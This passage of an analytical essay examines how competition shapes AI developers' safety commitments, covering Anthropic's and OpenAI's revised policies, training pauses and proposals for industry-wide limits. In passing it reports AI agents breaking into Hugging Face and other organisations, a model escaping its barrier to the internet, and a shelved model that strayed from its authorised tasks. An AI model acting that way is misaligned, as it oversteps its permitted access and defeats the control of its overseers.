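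They argued that companies are most likely to cooperate when the companies trust one another and all gain a lot from taking care. It also helps if a company loses little by being careful alone and gains little by cheating, and if everyone suffers when nobody takes care. The companies could still compete over everything else. Customers benefit when sellers agree to test for dangerous faults, unlike when sellers agree to keep prices high, as the vending agents did.

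### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out safeguards for increasingly dangerous models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, makes delays depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while it believes it has a "significant lead". If all its close competitors can already make such a case, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic does not promise to delay when a careless competitor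 is close behind, which is also when the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model takes the least care.

Anthropic reasons that if it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reported that one executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it should. The version Anthropic published in July still has an appendix on competitors.

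People disagree about how much of a promise Anthropic broke. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider, writing in a personal capacity, said the policy had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers made none. The writer conceded that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. In a reply on LessWrong, a critic recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding.

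The new text is strong evidence that rivals affect what a developer is willing to promise, because Anthropic cites them as its reason. It is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do, since a company can be more careful than its policy requires. A company that wanted more freedom anyway could also cite competition as a convenient reason.

OpenAI had made a similar change a year earlier in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which introduced a new version of its process for preventing severe harm. According to Fortune (2025), critics objected to a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own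 safeguards "more protective".

Even with those conditions, one careless developer could lead the others to lower their standards. If OpenAI relaxed its rules but stayed only slightly safer than the careless firm, Anthropic would have fewer careful competitors to match.

### Pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The following month, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework and introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. If that means 20 per cent more computing for the same work, a rival without such monitoring could do 20 per cent more work on the same computers.

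On 20 September a model OpenAI was training got round the barrier between it and the internet. The company then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI says that it holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and accepts that its new requirements slow down releases.

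Anthropic took similar steps after its own models broke into three organisations during tests. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These pauses may reflect sincere concern for safety, fear of losing customers, or fear of provoking strict regulation. Staff may also have influenced the decisions. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, links OpenAI's more cautious mood in September to resignations and to public warnings from former researchers. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Pausing training may have freed some computers for paying customers, which would have made the pause less costly.

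OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is slightly better evidence of restraint, because it gave up sales by doing so. But an agent that strays from its authorised tasks is also a poor product, so a company worried only about its reputation might have shelved it too.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced another delay. Anthropic would put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said the delay didn't follow an incident. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, quotes him as calling the delay "substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

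The same report mentions METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Progress that would have taken 12 months at the old pace would take six at the new one, or about seven and a half with the delay, so Anthropic would still be moving much faster than before.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. Anthropic had also kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. But the blog accepts that something was probably delayed, because Anthropic's prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and false statements in a prospectus are legally risky. The prospectus listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic's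 progress relative to competitors.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. The index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution. It still makes it unlikely that investors thought six weeks would cost the company much.

A longer delay came earlier in the year. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and, by his own estimate, had probably lost much of its several-month lead. If he is right, this is the best evidence that a developer will let rivals catch up for the sake of safety, since most of the delay came before the summer's incidents.

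Competition for staff can also push developers towards caution. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but suspects that some recruits name a practice to please their new employer. The blogger also objects that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to build superintelligence itself.

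### Asking for a common pace

In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the possibility of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, though Siddiqui noted that agreement might be hard to reach. The next day Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for AI companies to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. Altman said he agreed. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI and Anthropic also promised to let outside evaluators work inside them.

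By November both companies wanted common rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argued that the size of the risk depends on the choices of AI's developers and the societies that govern it. Amodei called for compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and for a ban on training or deploying models above certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. He still opposed stopping AI development altogether, partly because he feared authoritarian states would get ahead.

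Anthropic also decided to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on more capable ones, and asked Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. It is therefore willing to wait at least four times as long if its rivals must wait too. Part of that gap may reflect caution about a new rule, which Amodei called an experiment. But the two-team model also predicts the gap, because a rule that binds everyone lets each team take more care without falling behind.

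OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development in late November, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea a week later. Under their plan, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before building a model above an agreed threshold. They cited the competitive disadvantage caused by the September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

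The requests suggest that both companies doubt that customers alone will set a safe pace, because companies that trusted markets to reward caution would have less reason to ask for such rules. They don't want to abolish competition, though. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* quotes Altman and Brockman as favouring an industry in which many companies can succeed over a race with one winner. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, such an industry would reduce enmity, because losing would matter less.

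The OpenAI plan would measure progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI published its own figures even though they could help competitors. Regulators would need such figures to enforce a threshold. But without an enforceable threshold, the figures would mainly show developers how close their rivals are, and in the race model, knowing this usually makes developers less careful.

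Existing rules change developers' incentives only a little. On 29 September six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would risk its reputation but not a fine. California's SB 53 is binding and lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published safety framework. That is very little for a company like Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public. Because developers write these frameworks themselves, the fine also gives them a reason to promise less. New York's RAISE Act, another binding state law, takes effect in January 2027.

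### The case against a slowdown

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that the industry didn't need to slow down together. ETV Bharat reported that he cited Meta's decision to delay a Muse model over safety and security concerns. If each company holds back its own dangerous models, an industry-wide slowdown would needlessly delay the safe ones too.

But the record of other industries suggests that companies are less likely to hold back a product when it would mostly harm outsiders. One delay also isn't enough to show how Meta would behave in a closer race.

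Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video start-up Argil, made a different objection to Amodei's plan. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he complained that Amodei said nothing about controlling the officials who would enforce it. He also argued that large companies can afford many lawyers, so they would write the rules and shut out newcomers. In the race model, having fewer developers usually lowers the risk of disaster, but the remaining developers would also have more market power.

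Safety delays could also let foreign rivals catch up. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to 12 months at most. If the law delayed American developers by 90 days for each new model and Chinese developers didn't wait, two such delays could erase a six-month lead. The lead would probably shrink by less than that, because developers could still sell the new model and use it for safety research while they waited.

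Some American rivals haven't slowed down either. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. If Google wins many customers from OpenAI as a result, OpenAI will find its next pause harder to justify to investors.
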